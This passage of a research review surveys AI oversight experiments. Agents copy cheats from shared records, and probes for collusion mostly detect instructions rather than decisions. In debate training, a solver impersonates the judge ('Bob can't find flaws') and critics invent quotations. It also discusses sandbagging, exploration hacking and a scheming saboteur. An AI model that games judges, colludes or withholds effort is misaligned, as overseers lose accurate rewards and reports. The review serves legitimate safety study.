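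Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the other experiments, so those show how cheating spreads rather than how often it starts. Catching a cheat was not enough to stop other agents from copying it if they could still read it. In one of these experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat. In another, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%.

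The behaviour sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes from the first.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the planted honest agents stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective in teams where a cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record,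 and 82% of agents in those teams cheated.

The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These agents were solving problems, not helping anyone rate a system, and they cheated mostly by imitation rather than by a joint plan. But critics that share notes could also pick up each other's errors by imitation, even if they started out independent. If they could see which critiques the judge had accepted, they could also learn what the judge lets through.

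### When several agents act as one

It can be hard to tell whether agents are colluding if they have no agreement and no single leader. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines collective agency by behaviour alone. A group counts as one agent if modelling its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal correctly predicts what it does.

They start with a single decision-maker. Let *U* measure how well an outcome serves some goal, and let *c* stand for how everything else in the situation behaves, including the other agents. The decision-maker counts as an agent with that goal if, for every *c*, its strategy is one of those that maximise:

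expected value of *U*, given the strategy and *c*

If *U* were constant, every strategy would be equally good, so anything would pass this test. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require a non-trivial agent to act differently in at least some circumstances.

The next step is to replace several agents in a detailed causal model with one agent in a simpler model. The replacement is valid if the simpler model preserves the detailed model's causal relationships, so that it also predicts correctly when somebody intervenes on part of the system.

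Their main example is a common design for learning systems with two parts, an actor and a critic. (This critic gives a score, unlike the critics that write comments for a judge.) The actor picks the action the critic scores highest, and the critic tries to predict the real reward. Neither part tries to maximise the real reward, but together they behave as if they did.

In a successful debate, each debater wants to win, but together they behave as if they wanted the judge to reach the right verdict. Whether this joint behaviour is a problem therefore depends on which goal best predicts it. To test for a shared goal of helping the system under study, a developer could change which verdict would benefit that system. If both debaters changed their arguments to favour that verdict, whatever their individual rewards, this would be evidence that they shared the goal. The test would work even if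 the debaters had never communicated, but it is hard to think of the right goal to test.

### What collusion monitors detect

Another way to detect collusion is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers have reported probes that identify colluding agents almost perfectly. But Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that these probes mostly detect that someone told an agent to collude rather than that the agent decided to.

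Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 simulated code reviews. In the main runs, some agents received private instructions to steer the group towards a particular decision. Earlier tests had compared agents like these with agents that had no such instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added a third group, which received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

The published probe did no better than guessing at distinguishing colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second published detector, which the researchers rebuilt, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing. In repeats with another task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of each drop may have come from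 giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input.

The timing of a test can also exaggerate how well a monitor works. A rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.99 after the committee had voted, but detected nothing before the vote. Monitors that read only the public discussion did poorly before the vote because in 57% of the attempts none of the colluders had yet argued openly for their option.

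To test whether a probe could detect the decision to collude, the researchers invited agents to collude and told them the choice was theirs. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions. Used as a monitor, it caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote and raised false alarms in 1% of the other discussions. The researchers also trained the goal into some agents so they needed no instruction, and probes identified those agents almost perfectly.

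Models' internal activity therefore contains some evidence of collusion, but a monitor that relies on finding an instruction would have had nothing to detect in Cahyono's game. These probes also need access to a model's internals, which an outside developer may not provide.

### Whether highly capable AIs can check one another

People can still test and restart the models in these experiments. People disagree about whether AI systems far more capable than their overseers could reliably check one another.

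Eric Drexler has argued that developers can use several very capable systems without the systems colluding. One reason for optimism is that a single honest report can expose a conspiracy among the checkers. If each of five checkers had an independent 20% chance of reporting a plot, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. But if they were copies that always made the same choice, the chance would be only 20%.

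The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, reports that Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, thinks superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. If so, Alice and Bob could deliberately lose debates to help each other, even if neither could retaliate later. Hotz thinks each would try to persuade the other to cooperate and then betray it, so both would defect.

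Hotz suggests that the disagreement depends on whether AIs will resemble formal systems or remain "inscrutable weight matrices". If an AI could prove how it would behave, another AI might have reason to trust it. That would be much harder if neither could interpret the other's workings. Better tools for understanding AI systems could therefore help people oversee them, but also help the systems make credible deals with each other.

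Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that superalignment, the problem of aligning AI far more capable than people, is probably beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement. This dispute is broader than the one about collusion, because someone could believe that a careful developer could keep AI checkers independent and still doubt that any company would be careful enough.

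Results from current models give some support to both sides. In Cahyono's game, one new agent that followed the rules was enough to end mutual acceptance after the reward had stopped. While the reward continued, most newcomers soon colluded too. The agents in METR's investigation coordinated on a large scale, but nobody had assigned them to check one another. None of these results test the case that matters most for debate, in which two capable agents have opposite rewards, share a hidden aim and can predict each other's choices.

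### Keeping the agents independent

Using models from different developers should make the agents less likely to share a hidden aim. It can also reduce shared mistakes, as Chen and colleagues found when pairs of models looked for errors, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this benefit shrinks as models improve. A different model can also still learn to collude. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a new agent running on another model, and the reward continued, the pair re-established collusion within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Pairs with the same mix of models but no history of collusion established it in 38 of 90.

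Training the agents separately keeps them from adapting to each other. This may reduce collusion more among simple learning agents than among language models. Cahyono cites a study in which pricing programs stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had fitted its strategy to its old rival. The language models had instead learned to treat a summary as good enough evidence, and they did so with any partner. Separate training also won't remove errors that come from similar data.

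Agents also need to be separate while they work. Vaid's results suggest collecting each critic's findings before it sees anyone else's, and removing rejected work from shared records instead of just labelling it. Agents in a debate can't be kept apart entirely, because they have to answer each other, but a developer can withhold the transcripts of earlier debates.

Replacing colluding agents helps only if the developer also deals with what the agents remember and what they gain by colluding. When one agent was replaced, the other kept its habit of colluding. Replacing both removed the habit, but while the reward continued, all 15 new DeepSeek pairs were colluding within five rounds. Removing the character limit worked better than any penalty, because the agents could then follow the rule and still earn the reward. Before replacing agents that break a rule, a developer should check whether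 they can follow it.

Test items with known answers can show how independent two checkers are. Suppose a developer plants 100 faults and each checker, working alone, misses 20. If their errors are independent, they should miss about four of the same faults. If they miss the same 15, the second checker adds little. The developer can then let them work together on a similar set. If they miss many more faults working together than they did alone, they may be colluding or copying each other's mistakes.

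The test has to reproduce the conditions of the real work. Cahyono's colluders rejected nearly all the planted faults once they could send complete logs, so a test under those conditions would not have shown how they behaved under the old limit. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, so testing them one at a time would have missed most of the cheating. An agent that recognises that a fault was planted can report it and still overlook real ones, so a good score on test items is weak evidence that it catches real faults unless it can't tell the test items from ordinary work.

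## Training AI systems on ratings made with AI help

Most of the experiments described so far tested whether AI help makes a judge more accurate in rating existing work. Developers also want to use assisted ratings as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well. If the judge makes mistakes, training rewards the model for answers that cause those mistakes.

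Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If each accepted solution receives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.62. Solving another 10% of the problems would raise the average to 0.69, but using a phrase that made the judge accept anything would raise it to 1 once the phrase was in every answer. The phrase might appear in only one answer in a thousand at first, too rarely for anyone checking a sample to notice, but it would receive the full reward every time. Exploiting the judge in this way is called reward hacking, and it can ruin a rating scheme that worked well before training began.

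In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with other models as judges. Each judge saw the problem and the trained model's solution but not the right answer, and had no critic to help it. The table shows how the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, changed over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers that were right | Answers the judge accepted |
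|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The accepted answers could look ordinary. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. When Wang rewarded this model for right answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points. The smaller model did not measurably improve even with that reward, but it did not get much worse.

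### The first debaters trained to win

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained models to debate, but the training did not make the judge significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first debate training that did. The debates were about QuALITY questions, and the judge could not see the story. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, the researchers played out the rest of the debate after each one, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

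The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved. Consultants, which were trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to persuade the training judge in particular.

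Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read side-by-side speeches for both answers, written by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, so they could not test whether debate training makes a model answer questions better.

### Training a solver against a critic

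Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this with more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model to solve competition maths problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Zachary Kenton also led the 2024 study of untrained debaters described earlier.

1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acting as solver, writes a solution.
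2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides eight separate times whether the solver's final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training updates the model in both roles. The judge stays the same throughout.

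Both players can write reasoning that the other player and the judge can't read. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic. They also trained a model on the right answers to estimate the highest accuracy they could expect.

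### Measuring whether the judge still works

The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Like macro-F1, it exposes a judge that approves nearly everything. It uses all four combinations of a right or wrong answer with an accepting or rejecting verdict:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP (true positives) is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP (false positives) is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN (false negatives) is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0.

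Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right solutions and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so its MCC is 0.61. Later, the solver still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 68 of those and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, and the judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 71%. But its MCC drops to 0.15, because it now accepts wrong solutions almost as often as right ones. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

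### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

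Here the performance gap recovered measures the solver's accuracy, not the judge's:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

The gain is only about two percentage points, and 45% sounds large because the ceiling is so close to the baseline. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The result comes from four training runs with a critic, three without, and one with the right answers.

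The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a developer can stop at the peak only if it can measure accuracy, and a developer with the right answers would not need an AI judge. On tasks where the developer lacks the right answers, training would probably continue past the peak, and without a critic the model would get worse while its reward went up.

Debate training also took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may itself have delayed some of the hacking, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

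### Impersonating the judge

The solver that trained without a critic learned to add evaluations to its own solutions, written as if by the judge or by a critic named Bob who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions contained these when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

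In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Given only that letter 8 was typed before lunch, the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 was the first one typed after lunch, which gave 128 orders. It added that "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others.

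Tricks like this work on almost any problem, so they carry over easily to new ones. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, models trained on right answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. For models trained on the judge's verdicts, the difference in reward between old and new problems was much smaller. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

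Late in training, the solver that trained with a critic had none of these impersonation habits, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm right solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was right, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. A critic with instructions to attack ended up behaving the same way. Elasky and colleagues had found that an untrained critic can help by agreeing with a right answer, but training with this reward removes that habit.

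The rewards also led solvers to abandon instructions to lie. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers and hide the error. These solvers complied at first, sometimes clumsily, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later they ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the other solvers. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because an instruction is easier to abandon than a goal a model has learned.

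### Rebuttals and weaker judges

To see how much the judge's ability mattered, Kenton and colleagues turned off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was much easier to hack, and the critic found new ways to exploit it. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and made its accusations in bold and capital letters.

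Letting the solver reply to the critique made the judge more reliable, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the standard judge and a critic but no reply. The solver also used capital letters and accusations in its replies, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference. Earlier studies of untrained debaters had also mostly found little benefit from rebuttals, so replies may help mainly when the judge cannot recognize a critic's bluff on its own.

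Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang questions whether this gap is the cause. If it were, a judge with a bigger lead over the model should take longer to fool. But with a 3B judge about six times the size of its model, the rate of false approvals had risen halfway to the maximum after about 26 steps, while with a 7B judge about five times the size of its model, this took about 90 steps. Across 12 pairings, the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly it was eventually fooled. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas scalable oversight is meant for the opposite situation.

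### When the critic hacks the judge

In the team's early experiments, the critic could write as much as it liked. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The solver's accuracy collapsed, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. The main results therefore depend on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. But a word limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error at length, even when the judge needs the explanation.

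Another team trained a Qwen3 model in a similar way at about the same time. Its solver became more accurate, but its critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with a solution and then denounced it in the final speech.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of problems. Before training, the Qwen model could already solve most of the other team's easier problems and judge solutions well. They think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' model still had much to learn in both roles. Their explanation is plausible but untested. Strict word limits may also have helped, since Kenton and colleagues' critic overwhelmed the judge without them.

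A solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. For example, if the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution still receives three times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training still favours right solutions.

Whether a dishonest critic is a problem depends on what the developer wants from the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that it may lie if this makes the solver more accurate. But someone rating a finished piece of work needs the judge's verdict to be right, so a critic that has learned to persuade the judge to reject good work is no use to them, however much it helped the solver.

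### Whether the critic needs training too

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried an approximation. For each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A judge scored every combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver picked the highest-scoring of *n* solutions drawn at random. With *N* solutions in total, the one with rank *k*, counting up from the worst, has this chance of being picked:

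(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if the choice were random. Raising *n* simulates more training without changing the model.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions this way raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well made almost no difference, so an untrained critic seemed to be enough. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

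The disagreement may come from the difference in methods. Selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes. Over a long training run, a solver can develop tricks it would almost never have produced at the start, including ones that get past a particular critic, and a fixed critic can't adapt to them. Arcadia Alignment does not consider its result conclusive, and suspects that a trained critic may start to matter on harder problems or under stronger optimisation.

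### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* works out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate training. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then returns something like a research paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

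1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a set limit while the model is in use.
4. The model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with errors at that rate.

The second claim requires a debate protocol that can handle errors neither debater can locate, and judges whose systematic mistakes are limited. To support the third claim, the developer would keep holding debates about the agent's actions while it is in use and retrain the agent on the results.

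The fourth restricts the argument to settings that can tolerate some errors, which excludes any where a single bad action could be catastrophic. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run and 0.1% of them are bad, or two on average. If serious sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors occur independently, about one run in 20,000 would contain that many. But a scheming model might behave perfectly in most runs and save its bad actions for a few. With the same average, up to one run in five could then contain ten, so the developer needs more than a low average error rate. In the sketch, the developer isolates each run and resets the data centre afterwards so that errors can't build up, but the sketch notes that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

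The authors do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They stress most the lack of evidence for the first claim.

### Strategies a model never tries

Training can reinforce only what a model does. If a debater never uses a winning counterargument, it will never be rewarded for it. A model could therefore avoid certain arguments on purpose to keep training from changing its behavior, which is called exploration hacking. To rule this out, the safety case needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up much higher rewards. One suggestion is to hold the first debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward hardly drops, the first debater was probably not withholding stronger arguments. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

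The maths experiment offers some evidence that training can reach a stable point. Kenton and colleagues tested solvers from different stages of training against critics from earlier and later stages, and both roles appeared to stop improving after about 40% of the training. This is consistent with a stable point, but it does not rule out a better strategy. The small models that Guan and Hou trained with prover-estimator debate did not reach a stable point.

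Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested how well training removes deliberate underperformance. They first trained a Llama model to accept false health claims while continuing to challenge false claims on other subjects. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts, using judges that differed in how often they punished it for accepting false health claims. The model recovered more slowly when the judge punished this mistake less often. Even with a judge that always punished it, the model was catching only about 74% of false health claims after 6,380 training steps, though it was still improving. A model that had not first been trained to underperform had levelled off near 90% much earlier.

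In a second experiment, two copies of a Qwen3 model debated exam questions with instructions to underperform only on health questions. Accuracy recovered more slowly on health than on other subjects, and longer debates widened the difference. The debaters agreed with each other less often on the health questions, and judges usually penalised attempts to underperform, which is evidence against collusion as the cause.

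The real cause was that improvement on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health. Health questions made up about 14% of the training. When Brown and colleagues raised that share to half, both groups recovered at the same rate. When the models were not instructed to underperform, training on other subjects alone improved health answers almost as much. A developer who saw rewards rising across most of the training could therefore miss a subject on which the model had barely changed, even if the model was not hiding anything skilfully.

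### Human judges and contested questions

None of these training experiments used human judges, and it is hard to see how one could, because training needs so many verdicts. Even Wang's small runs needed 64 verdicts per step, or 9,600 over 150 steps. If each verdict took a person an hour, as comparisons of professional work did in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, one run would take over five years of full-time work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of debate and audit the results instead of giving the rewards.

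In the safety case, people judge a sample of debates and a model learns to imitate their judgements. The developer then has to show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the imitation adds few more, since training could exploit either. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on an imitation of human judgement, with no opponent to argue back, it learned to mislead people.

People may also fall for different tricks. A critic's capital letters might irritate a mathematician, but a confident appeal to a familiar theorem might still fool them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* raises concerns about training pipelines that leave people out. But the people who benefited from debate in that study never faced debaters that had practised on them thousands of times.

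Mathematics also suits debate training unusually well, because a critic can point to a wrong step and a judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or plausible arguments on subjective questions. They scored only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as a success. They also did not measure whether debate training made the model more honest in other work, although that honesty is a large part of why they want to prevent reward hacking.

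A contested question, such as whether an agent took reasonable risks, may have no answer key from which to calculate an MCC. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small judge and using the judgments of a more capable model, kept out of the training, in place of an answer key. This would expose tricks that work only on the small judge, but not ones that exploit a mistake the two models share. Experts would still have to examine some answers, including ones from late in training, when any hacking is likely to be worst.
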